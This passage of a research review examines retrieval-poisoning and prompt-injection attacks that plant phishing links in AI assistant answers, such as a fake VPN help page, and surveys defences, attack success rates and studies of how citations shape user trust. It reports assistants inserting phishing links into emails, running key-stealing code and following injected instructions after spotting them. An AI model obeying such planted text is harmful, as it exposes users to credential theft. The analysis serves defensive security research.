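POISONCRAFT's documents resemble those in the top row. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o mini filtered out 86.4 percent of corpus poisoning documents and all of those made with the kind of token search that POISONCRAFT uses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, look for words that a language model would be unlikely to fill in if they were hidden, and report removing over 90 percent of poisoned content. So the published attack probably survived its three tests partly because of which tests were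 chosen.

Even when the planted text is gibberish, a perplexity filter flags some genuine text too. Just under 5 percent of Qian's genuine passages score above 50. If the same holds for all 2.7 million texts behind Natural Questions, the filter would flag up to about 130,000 genuine texts alongside POISONCRAFT's 13,400. Checking only the fetched documents is more practical, since losing one genuine document in twenty often does little harm. RAGuard, the defence in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), takes this approach, fetching extra documents and then removing suspicious ones based on their perplexity and their similarity to one another.

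Zhang and colleagues had much less success with perplexity. On Natural Questions, their filter changed the success rate of each of the 13 attacks by at most 4 percentage points. They attribute this to the variety of sources in a knowledge base, which makes it hard to choose one threshold for all of them.

The larger problem is that an attacker can write normal prose. Qian's method limits perplexity while it optimises the text, then has a language model add the false claim in the style of the passage. Chen and colleagues have a language model rewrite a whole document, and their filter caught 2.6 percent of the results. Both attacks plant false answers, and neither paper tests a link. But a sentence that recommends a help page is no odder than one that states a false fact, so there is little reason to expect these filters to catch it more often. A planted link may even be safer for the attacker,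 because everything else on the page can be true and the page can look like a colleague wrote it to help, as in the VPN case.

Checking the wording of the answer does not help much either. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that answers under attack can have lower perplexity, meaning more predictable wording, than harmless ones. Their detector instead uses attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input. Attention spreads across the fetched documents in a harmless answer but concentrates on the planted ones under attack. The detector can flag an attack even when the final answer stays the same, which makes it more promising for planted links than most. But the concentration may be much weaker when an assistant takes the VPN steps from the IT guide and only one closing sentence from the planted page.

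A stricter filter can make the assistant less accurate. TrustRAG, the most effective defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, groups the fetched documents by similarity, discards suspicious groups and has the model answer from the rest and from its own knowledge. It kept false answers on Natural Questions to between 3 and 6 percent. However, its accuracy was only 68 to 72 percent, compared with 82 percent for the undefended system without an attack. In the logs, TrustRAG often discarded every fetched document when all were harmless. The loss of accuracy would probably be larger in a workplace, since the model's own knowledge doesn't cover internal procedures.

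### Cleaning hidden text and requiring citations

Other filters leave the documents in place and remove text that a person would not see. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* tests this on 6,200 social-media-style pages, with instructions planted in places such as invisible page elements, image descriptions and zero-width characters. With no defence, models followed the planted instruction on 24.9 percent of questions. Stripping hidden page elements lowered this to 13.1 percent. Standardising the characters, which removes invisible ones and replaces look-alikes, lowered it only to 21.3 percent on its own, but of the two filters, only this one worked against zero-width characters.

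The benchmark also includes a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a passage from the fetched documents, and the system regenerates any sentence that doesn't. With this rule and both kinds of cleaning, the rate fell to 4.7 percent. On 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums, it was 4.3 percent, and 5.4 percent when the testers adapted the instructions to get past the defences.

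Instructions in the visible text of a page caused 49 percent of the remaining failures. Cleaning can't remove these instructions without also removing content that readers are meant to see. The citation rule was the most effective measure against them and cut such failures by 78 percent.

The citation rule would probably do less against a planted link than against an order to delete files. A model can't easily support such an order with a citation, and in one of the benchmark's examples it refused the order and cited the relevant steps instead. But it can accurately cite a wiki page for a sentence that sends the employee to a help page, because the rule checks that a source contains the statement, and the attacker has already put it there.

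### Counting domains

The methods described so far examine one document or one answer at a time. POISONCRAFT is much easier to detect across many answers, because it puts the same address into a large share of them. An operator can extract every link from a sample of answers and count how often each domain, the part of the address that names the website, appears.

If a share p of all answers contains the link, the probability that none of n randomly chosen answers contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For POISONCRAFT with Contriever on Natural Questions, p is about 0.32, so the probability for ten answers is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 percent. With reranking, p falls to 0.25 and the probability rises to about 6 percent. With SimCSE and no defence, the probability is 19 percent for ten answers and below 1 percent for 30.

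The operator also has to recognise the link as out of place. In 1,000 answers, the attacker's domain would appear about 320 times, after questions on television, tax law and medicine. Few domains other than the company's own would normally appear so often across such different subjects. The attack works about equally well with any address, so an attacker could spread the links over many domains. The operator would then have to count all unfamiliar domains together. Even that count would miss a page on a file-sharing service that the company already uses, and the operator would have to check the link itself to catch it.

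A narrow attack is far harder to find by sampling answers. If the planted page affects only questions about VPN passwords, and the link appears in 1 answer in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. The operator needs roughly 3,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of including the link at least once. An operator who counts links can therefore see an attack on all questions that individual users can't, but a narrow attack can stay hidden from both.

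Software can count the links in every answer, so sampling isn't needed, but the attacker's domain will be one of many that appear only once or twice. If a company assistant should link to only a few dozen sites, checking the domains in its answers against a list of those sites would expose the attacker's. Rare domains are normal in AI search, which may cite thousands of unfamiliar sites a day.

The operator can also sample by subject. If half of the answers about VPN passwords contain the link, a random sample of ten such answers has about a 0.1 percent chance of missing it, however rare the subject is overall. The operator must guess which subjects an attacker would choose, and questions about logins, payments and software downloads are sensible places to start.

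## How far the attack works outside the laboratory

POISONCRAFT's main results come from systems whose retriever the attacker could copy, but many assistants use an encoder that nobody outside the vendor can download. OpenAI, for example, sells access to encoders, which it calls embedding models. A customer sends in text and gets back a vector without seeing inside the model. Shao and colleagues tested whether planted documents tuned to one retriever also work on others, including three of OpenAI's. The table shows the percentage of test questions from Natural Questions for which at least one planted document ranked in the top 50.

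| Documents tuned to | Contriever | SimCSE | OpenAI ada-002 | OpenAI 3-small | OpenAI 3-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 68.97 | 5.14 | 4.13 | 3.15 | 5.36 |
| SimCSE | 20.64 | 41.78 | 5.72 | 4.56 | 5.61 |

Contriever retrieved the documents tuned to it 69 percent of the time, but OpenAI's models retrieved them only 3 to 5 percent of the time. Those rates are for 50 fetched documents, so an assistant that fetches five would retrieve a planted one even less often. Shao and colleagues measured only retrieval in this test, but if a model then passed on the link about half the time, as GPT-4o-mini did with twenty documents, the link would appear in 2 or 3 percent of answers.

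Picking documents at random would have worked better. If planted documents make up 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, as in the main tests, 50 random picks include at least one of them about 22 percent of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The optimised string probably exploits quirks of the encoder it was tuned to, and for another encoder it is a jumble of words that doesn't resemble any specific question.

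Shao and colleagues still describe the attack as effective across retrievers, mainly because it did better than corpus poisoning, which reached only 0.8 to 2.3 percent on OpenAI's models. They also say that transfer between retrievers needs improvement. But transfer can sometimes work much better, as when SimCSE's documents reached 21 percent on Contriever, so keeping the choice of retriever secret is not a dependable defence.

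### Tuning documents to a commercial encoder

An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by buying access to the same encoder. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a USENIX Security paper, tests an attacker who has this access but can't see the knowledge base or the inside of any model. It argues that most earlier work on indirect prompt injection skipped the hardest step, which is getting the malicious text retrieved. Some tests put the text in the user's latest email and then had the user ask about that email, so they couldn't show whether an ordinary question would have retrieved it. Shao and colleagues measured both how often planted links were retrieved and how often they appeared in the answer, but only with retrievers that the attacker could download.

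The tests used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions from each. For each question, the attacker planted one document and the retriever fetched five. The retriever fetched the planted document for nearly every question in most collections, and usually for more than 80 percent in the two hardest. On a collection of financial questions, it fetched the planted document for 90 percent of questions with OpenAI's encoder and for all of them with each of seven others. Tuning each document to OpenAI's encoder cost about $0.21.

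The paper's own transfer test is consistent with Shao and colleagues' result. Documents tuned to Contriever never reached the top five on OpenAI's encoder, and those tuned to the other six encoders did so for 10 to 30 percent of questions. Documents tuned to OpenAI's encoder succeeded 74 percent of the time on average across all eight encoders. Every individual rate is a multiple of ten, so the test probably used few questions.

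Unlike POISONCRAFT's attacker, this one has to know the question in advance. Knowing it approximately may be enough, since rewording the questions reduced the attack's retrieval success by less than 10 percent on most collections. An attacker targeting employees who have forgotten their VPN passwords can guess roughly what they will ask, but this method can't put a link in answers to every question.

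The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-closest genuine document averaged a similarity of 0.82 to the question where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A company wiki with five good pages on VPN passwords should therefore be harder to attack than one with only one.

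After the retriever fetches the planted document, the attack works only if the model follows it. In the paper's detailed results, the median success rate for forcing a fixed reply is 70 percent across combinations of model and document collection, and only about a fifth of the combinations reach 90 percent. The paper nevertheless describes the success rate as often close to 100 percent. The tests used open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families.

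The paper also tested assistants that can act on a user's email. The test used one person's mailbox from the archive of the energy company Enron and ten questions its owner might ask. For each question, the attacker planted one email. The assistant could search the mailbox, send messages, look up contacts and run code. In a second set-up, several AI agents divided the work among themselves. The table gives success rates in percent for the version of the attack whose emails matched the questions most closely.

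| What the planted email told the assistant to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16 | 4 |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84 | 74 |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98 | 84 |
| Run code that steals login keys | 2 | 22 |
| Run the same code, with several agents | 80 | 36 |

The retriever fetched the planted email in nearly every case, so the differences arose after retrieval. Both models usually added a phishing link to a message but rarely gave the fixed answer. That suits an attacker who wants to add something to the assistant's normal work. But these links went to other people by email, whereas reference injection puts the link in the answer to the user. The test didn't check whether the user also got a correct answer.

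The jump from 2 to 80 percent for GPT-4o shows how much the surrounding system matters. The paper suggests that the agent running the code saw neither the planted email nor the user's question, and trusted the request because it came from another agent.

These conditions are more realistic than POISONCRAFT's, but they are still those of a laboratory. Ten questions is a small sample, both models date from 2024, and none of the systems attacked was a deployed product. The test systems search by vector similarity alone, without the keyword search and reranker that together weakened Qian's false-answer attack.

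### Injections on the public web

Researchers can also look for injections that other people have already planted. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news reports and similar pages. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Data from two services that directly scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

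Few of these injections are meant to plant a link. The largest group, with 8,894 instances, is designed to disrupt the AI system, for example by making it return random numbers. Others are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material (4,093) or to expose bots (3,096). An injection can belong to several groups. Only 1,521 are meant to promote something, including 346, on ten hosts, designed to produce links that raise a site's search ranking.

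Two templates come close to planting links. One is an instruction for the model to send the user to a named domain and then stop. This isn't reference injection, because the user would get the address instead of an answer. It occurs 1,262 times, all on 359 pages of a single host. The other is an instruction for the model to treat the page as the authority on its subject and cite it. It occurs 541 times, also on one host. Each template could be the work of one site operator who added the same text to many pages.

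The VPN attacker adds a page to someone else's wiki, which seems rare on the public web. In the Common Crawl data, site operators themselves were responsible for 81 percent of the injections. Material from others, such as job adverts, accounted for 18 percent, and user comments for 2 percent.

These numbers are a lower limit, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, and the true number for reference injection is probably much higher. They found that 99 percent of the injections were orders for the model to abandon its task. But they had searched for phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, so their method was more likely to find injections of that kind. A wiki page that recommends a help page in ordinary words would contain none of these phrases. The archive also leaves out company wikis and other pages behind a login, as well as text that a site shows only to AI agents.

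The practice seems to be lasting and perhaps growing. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection then. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Known damage has been limited, but the security organisation OWASP still ranks prompt injection first among risks for applications built on language models, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026).

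### Do models obey what is already out there?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each one. Every model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. A person checked each response to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed (%) | Errors (%) |
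|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| HTML, with the page's markup | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Snapshot of the page's structure in a browser | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Raw response from the server | 0.2 | 25.8 |

Small models reading plain text followed 8 percent of the instructions, the highest rate. The other groups of models followed 2.4 to 3.4 percent in that form. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the lower rates for the other forms to the structure those forms keep. Markup can show that a sentence is invisible on the page or sits in a comment, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

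Many of the errors occurred because the page was too long for the model, and a model that fails to read a page can't follow the instructions in it. This makes the HTML and raw figures hard to interpret. The snapshots test the explanation better, because they caused few errors and the rate still fell from 3.9 to 1.1 percent.

Even the plain-text figure may be too low for injections that reach a model. Injections are often placed in HTML comments or in the headers that a server sends with a page. Software that extracts a page's text usually discards the comments and never receives the headers, so some of the 100 instructions may not have reached the models.

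Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25 percent of trials and small models in 5 percent, but in six cases a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did much the same in the Tibbs example.

### Why the rates are so far apart

In these trials the models received the page directly, without a retriever, so the 3.9 percent can be compared with POISONCRAFT's pass-on rate. That rate was 85 percent for GPT-4o-mini with Contriever and five documents on Natural Questions.

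The wording of the injections is a more likely cause of this gap than the age of the models. Most injections on the web are orders to drop the task and do something plainly unrelated, while POISONCRAFT's injection is a request to finish the task and add a link. The models' age can't explain most of the gap. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but the small models in the web trials still followed only 8 percent of the instructions.

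The task may matter too. Many models that were asked to summarise a page reported that it contained an odd instruction. Such a comment is less relevant when a model is answering a question from several documents. No one has yet separated these effects by putting the same planted sentence into both kinds of test.

Some workplace conditions favour the attacker. A RAG system often stores its documents as chunks of plain text, the form in which models most often followed injected instructions. The documents also come from a source the company trusts. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) note in *The Devil is in the Context* that some defences work by limiting what text from untrusted sources can make an assistant do. These defences may not cover an injection from a source that the system labels as trusted, as a company wiki might well be.

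### How well current models resist

The newest models follow far fewer injected instructions than those in the POISONCRAFT tests. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8.

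OpenAI's figures are similar, but they come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 2.9 to 3.8 percent for indirect attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that 2.87 percent of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded, compared with 0.01 percent of direct attacks, in which the attacker is the person typing.

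Even a low success rate can affect many people if a planted document stays in place. If an assistant fetched the same page for 1,000 questions and followed it 2.87 percent of the time, about 29 people would receive the link. But a single page is unlikely to match the average. VentureBeat describes February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a computer screen without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the success rate would have reached 98 percent after only 20 attempts. Some attacks must therefore work early while others keep failing, and a particular planted page could put its link into most answers or none. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

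Low scores also depend on which attacks the testers try. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used tests for the results to reveal much, so OpenAI trained another model to invent stronger attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more injections left some agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security company that sells help with such risks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

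Chang and colleagues examined nine injection benchmarks and found that most cover only a small part of the possible attacks. They classify attacks along nine dimensions, such as whether the injection is related to the user's topic and whether it lets the assistant finish the original task. Across all nine benchmarks, 13 percent of the possible pairings of categories had no test case. When they altered 40 existing cases to fill gaps, some attacks that had originally failed succeeded.

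Under this classification, a planted link in a correct answer is on topic, preserves the task and changes only what the assistant writes. The published rates for current models don't include a separate figure for this kind of attack. Models may resist it less well, as they did in Gong and colleagues' benchmark when the attacker's goal was close to the user's task.

All these tests also use planted text that contains an instruction. A model that never obeyed planted instructions could still pass on the help page's address in the VPN case if the attacker's page stated the address as a fact.

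## Why citations and correct answers make people trust a link

Once the help page's address is in the answer, the VPN attack depends on the employee opening the link. Researchers have suggested several reasons why she might: the correct steps make the link seem trustworthy, a citation makes the answer look checkable, checking takes effort, and the assistant sounds like a colleague giving advice. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on ordinary AI answers, and many of the effects are small.

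### What a correct answer vouches for

The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is the tendency to let an overall impression of something influence judgements of its separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which adapts a classic test of the effect for language models, notes that it occurs even when there is enough evidence that the qualities are independent. In the VPN case, the steps and the address come from different documents by different people, so accurate steps are not evidence that the address is safe. But the employee sees both in one reply and may judge them together.

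*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a correct answer affects trust in a chatbot. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Before learning whether the answer was right, participants rated correct answers as barely more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63 on a five-point scale). Among participants whose screenshot included a sign of the chatbot's confidence, trust in its responses rose by 0.45 points after they learned the answer was right and fell by 1.42 after they learned it was wrong.

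So an attacker who spoils the answer risks losing far more trust than a correct answer would have gained. But most of the effect came only after people knew the answer was right. The employee learns this by following the steps, so if she opens the link first, their success can't yet have reassured her.

People also use the answers they have seen to guess how well a model will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) compared such guesses with actual performance and found that people were better at predicting how other people would perform than how language models would. Several good answers about printers and passwords may therefore be a poor guide to what the assistant does next.

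A correct answer used to be better evidence that nobody had tampered with the assistant. In the PoisonedRAG tests on Natural Questions, 70 percent of answers were correct without the attack and at most 3 percent were correct under it, a ratio of more than 20. If reference injection leaves accuracy unchanged, this ratio is 1, and a correct answer doesn't help a reader judge whether the link is safe.

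The usual advice is to calibrate trust, which means trusting a system as much as its reliability warrants. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study that builds on Lee and See's model of calibrated trust, gives this advice to users of language models. The advice doesn't fully solve the problem, because the employee could know exactly how often the assistant gets IT instructions right and still misjudge its links, whose reliability depends on who can edit the wiki.

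### Trust as not checking

A citation gives the reader a way to check an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) explain its effect using the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which suggests that trust can be understood as "anti-monitoring". In their example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch him repair the car, but may still like being able to. This leads to two predictions about AI answers: people will trust an answer more if it has citations, and the people who look at the citations will be those who trust the answer less.

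Ding and colleagues add a second idea, social proof, which is the tendency to follow what others appear to do or endorse. A citation suggests that someone other than the chatbot endorses the answer.

A March 2024 experiment examined how citations affect trust in AI answers. Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the software cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, an answer came with no citations, one or five. Some groups got citations to relevant web pages, and others got unrelated pages from earlier participants' questions. The software found the relevant pages by searching Google for the finished text, so even those weren't the answer's sources.

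Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. (More citations may still make an answer more attractive, since *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of AI search preferred responses that had more of them.) After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 higher than with none.

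Ding and colleagues conclude that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the 0.13 is weak support for this. The two estimates behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09, and the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The design of the page supports the conclusion better. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the address only if they moved the mouse over the number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10 percent. For the other 90 percent, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one, so any reassurance must have come from the bracketed number itself. Relevance therefore can't explain much of the 0.27-point gap, some of which may be due to chance differences between the groups.

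As the anti-monitoring idea predicts, people who checked citations tended to give lower ratings. When they checked random citations, the average was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations. The experiment can't show whether checking caused doubt or people checked because they already had doubts. But participants who had looked at a random citation didn't trust the next answers any less, so what they found seems to have had no lasting effect.

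If people usually check a link because they doubt the answer, reference injection removes that reason. The steps the employee gets are clear and match what she sees on the screen, so nothing in them prompts her to check the link.

### Broken links reassure people too

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in the same month and into April 2024. Their 4,927 participants were broadly representative of American adults. Each participant entered the study to read nine responses from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated each response on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the response with a friend.

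| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI response with links, against one without | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad link among the links, against all valid | −0.021 | −0.008 |
| Same text presented as AI search, against traditional search | −0.043 | −0.141 |

The effect of links on trust is small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Li and Aral shuffled the assignment of people to groups 500 times, and 3 percent of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one, so the effect is probably not due to chance.

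The second row is the most relevant to planted links. In seven of the nine responses, Li and Aral could replace one link with a bad one without changing the text or the other links. Five of the replacement links were broken, and two led to a working but irrelevant page. Neither kind significantly changed trust. An attacker's link could also sit among good ones, but it would lead to a page designed to look relevant, so readers would have even less reason to react.

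Li and Aral also checked whether a bad link affected trust in later responses. People spent the most time on the first response they saw, and those who had links clicked more there, so that was their best chance to notice a bad one. A bad link in the first response didn't significantly change their trust in that response or in later ones.

Faulty citations are common in AI search even without an attacker. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models and found that 30.6 percent distorted their sources. Readers who get used to citations that look right, and seldom open them, have little chance of noticing the faulty ones.

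Links may have only a limited effect on trust. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, source icons beneath an answer didn't significantly raise trust compared with an answer without them, and any differences between the ways of presenting sources and confidence disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right. Participants saw a screenshot and couldn't click the icons, which may have weakened the effect.

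### Who trusts AI search, and who clicks

Li and Aral's participants trusted the same text slightly less when it was labelled as AI search than when it was labelled as a traditional search result, which seems to count against all of this. But the difference was only 0.043 points, and 27 percent of the shuffles produced one as large by chance. The drop in willingness to share was larger and had stronger statistical support. On these estimates, adding links to an AI response more than made up for the loss of trust from the label, but not for the loss of willingness to share.

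Trust in AI search was higher among people with a college degree, people who had worked in technology, frequent users of AI, and Republicans. But links raised trust more among people without a degree, people who hadn't worked in technology, and Democrats. Experience with AI made no significant difference to the effect of links, so a company can't assume that staff who use AI every day will be less swayed by them.

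Links significantly raised trust in responses about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not in those about the other six subjects, including vaccines and healthcare. None of the queries was about a practical task, such as resetting a password.

Li and Aral report that each extra point of people's trust in the AI responses went with 0.11 more clicks and 1.1 fewer seconds spent per response. This is weak evidence that trusting people open more links, because the count covers every click on the page, including those used to fill in the ratings, and about four fifths of the pages had no reference links. Trust also explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in clicks.

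Comparing responses with and without links is more useful. Links added 0.33 clicks and 5.9 seconds per response. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened about one link for every three responses. They may have been checking the response or just curious, and the click count doesn't show which.

### The effort of checking

People often accept a machine's output when checking it would mean looking something up. Psychologists call this automation bias, and studies of AI assistants usually discuss it as overreliance. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 percent said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. In interviews, one participant said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush, and another said a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research.

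Researchers find less checking when they observe what people do. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, but the students rarely looked at the references. They did so most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22 percent of references and clicked about 12 percent. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but larger experiments also found that most people don't check.

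In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people on difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta gave them an answer, sometimes a wrong one, with or without an explanation and three clickable sources. 189 people never opened a source, and 45 opened one in every task that offered them. When people opened a source, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1, and their final answer was correct 60 percent of the time instead of 49.

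Sources also made people in this experiment less likely to agree with Theta's wrong answers. Adding them lowered the agreement rate from 78 to 68 percent when Theta gave no explanation, and from 83 to 77 percent when it did. But sources also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

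The protection depended on genuine sources, which tended to contain accurate information, so someone who opened one could find out that Theta was wrong. With a planted link, the attacker controls the page. An employee who opens it to check whether it is legitimate sees a copy of her company's login screen, which will look like confirmation. A user who is suspicious enough to click but not to study the address may be deceived just like one who trusted the link from the start.

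Hovering over a link is safer than clicking it because hovering can show the address without opening the page, but this helps only if the user knows which addresses belong to the company.

A full answer may also discourage people from asking about the link. When Theta gave a correct answer without an explanation or sources, participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question in 71 percent of cases. When it included both, this fell to 13 percent. The employee's reply has detailed steps and a link to read more, so she may see no need to ask the assistant where the link came from or a colleague whether the page is official.

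### A voice that sounds like advice

The way an assistant talks may also affect how people judge it. In conversation, people generally expect others to try to tell the truth, a norm the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* that people extend this expectation to a machine that answers conversationally.

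They tested the idea in two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received the same information as static text like a Wikipedia entry, as a video of a chatbot typing it out, or through a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained errors. In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate texts when the voice assistant read them out than when they saw static text. For the chatbot, the difference from static text was significant only in the second experiment.

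In both experiments, people had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when they watched the chatbot than when they read static text (3.7 versus 2.5 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and 3.5 versus 2.6 in the second). Unbranded versions of the three formats gave the same pattern, so brand names can't explain the results.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One of the false texts promoted urine therapy. People found the false texts more credible as a ChatGPT conversation than as an article, and forum posts had the same advantage. This suggests that the conversational form matters at least as much as the idea that a computer wrote the text.

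Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also discuss truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear until something makes them suspect deception. An obvious mistake could make them suspicious, but a correct answer with a planted link contains none. The only warning may be the link's address, which is hidden behind the words "help page".

These results don't necessarily contradict Li and Aral's finding that people trusted text slightly less when it was labelled as AI. Li and Aral showed the text as a block on a search page with or without the label, while the other two experiments changed the format from an article or encyclopedia entry to a conversation. People may be a little wary of the label and still find a conversational answer convincing.

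Current assistants differ greatly in how personal their advice sounds. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited the product advice of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They took 117 shopping questions that real users had asked chatbots and submitted each one three times through the public interfaces, without logging in. The table covers the 700 responses that recommended at least one product or brand.

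| Share of product-recommending responses (%) | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79 | 7 | 2 |
| Calls a product the best | 73 | 43 | 48 |
| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82 | 94 | 97 |

A first-person preference is a phrase a friend might use, such as "my pick would be". The audit didn't measure how users reacted, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversational and human-like design could raise trust and the intention to buy. If a seller's planted document gets a product into an answer, ChatGPT's usual style could present it as the assistant's own choice rather than an item on a list. Gemini would more often present the same product without a personal endorsement. The audit covers general product questions asked from the Netherlands, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of advice,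 such as where to reset a password.

Asking again won't reliably expose a planted recommendation. When the auditors repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only 18 percent of the products named in either response appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the auditors counted different names for the same phone as different products. Still, users who ask twice should expect new products, so an unfamiliar one that appears only once isn't suspicious.

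The placement of citations can make it harder to see what they support. According to the audit, citations in the ChatGPT interface refer to the response as a whole, so a respectable source for one claim may seem to cover a planted sentence as well. Gemini attaches its citations to particular passages, but those passages made up a median of only 39 percent of the text in responses with citations. Uncited sentences are therefore normal in Gemini's responses too.

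### An experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments put a malicious link beside a true answer. Ding and colleagues varied the number and relevance of citations, Li and Aral used broken or irrelevant links, and the studies of conversational style used false claims with no planted link. No published experiment appears to have tested the combination, although some researchers have tested whether people notice and follow planted product recommendations.

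Readers don't have to click a citation for it to support a claim they have already seen, but the VPN attacker needs the employee to open the planted link and type in her password. She could rate her trust in the answer 8 out of 10 and still never open the link, because the steps had already solved her problem. A correct answer may therefore make a link more believable while giving the reader less reason to open it.

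Trust ratings can't show which effect is stronger, because trust and behaviour don't always change together. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows researchers the evidence for each claim in an AI answer. The 26 participants reported trusting the language model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly.

In a direct test, researchers could give people a practical task, such as resetting a password on a practice system, and vary whether the assistant's steps work and whether its link leads to a familiar or unfamiliar address. They would record who opens the link, whether they open it before or after trying the steps, and who enters a password. If working steps made people more likely to open the unfamiliar address, that would be direct evidence that a correct answer makes people trust the link beside it.

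## Whether people notice a planted recommendation and act on it

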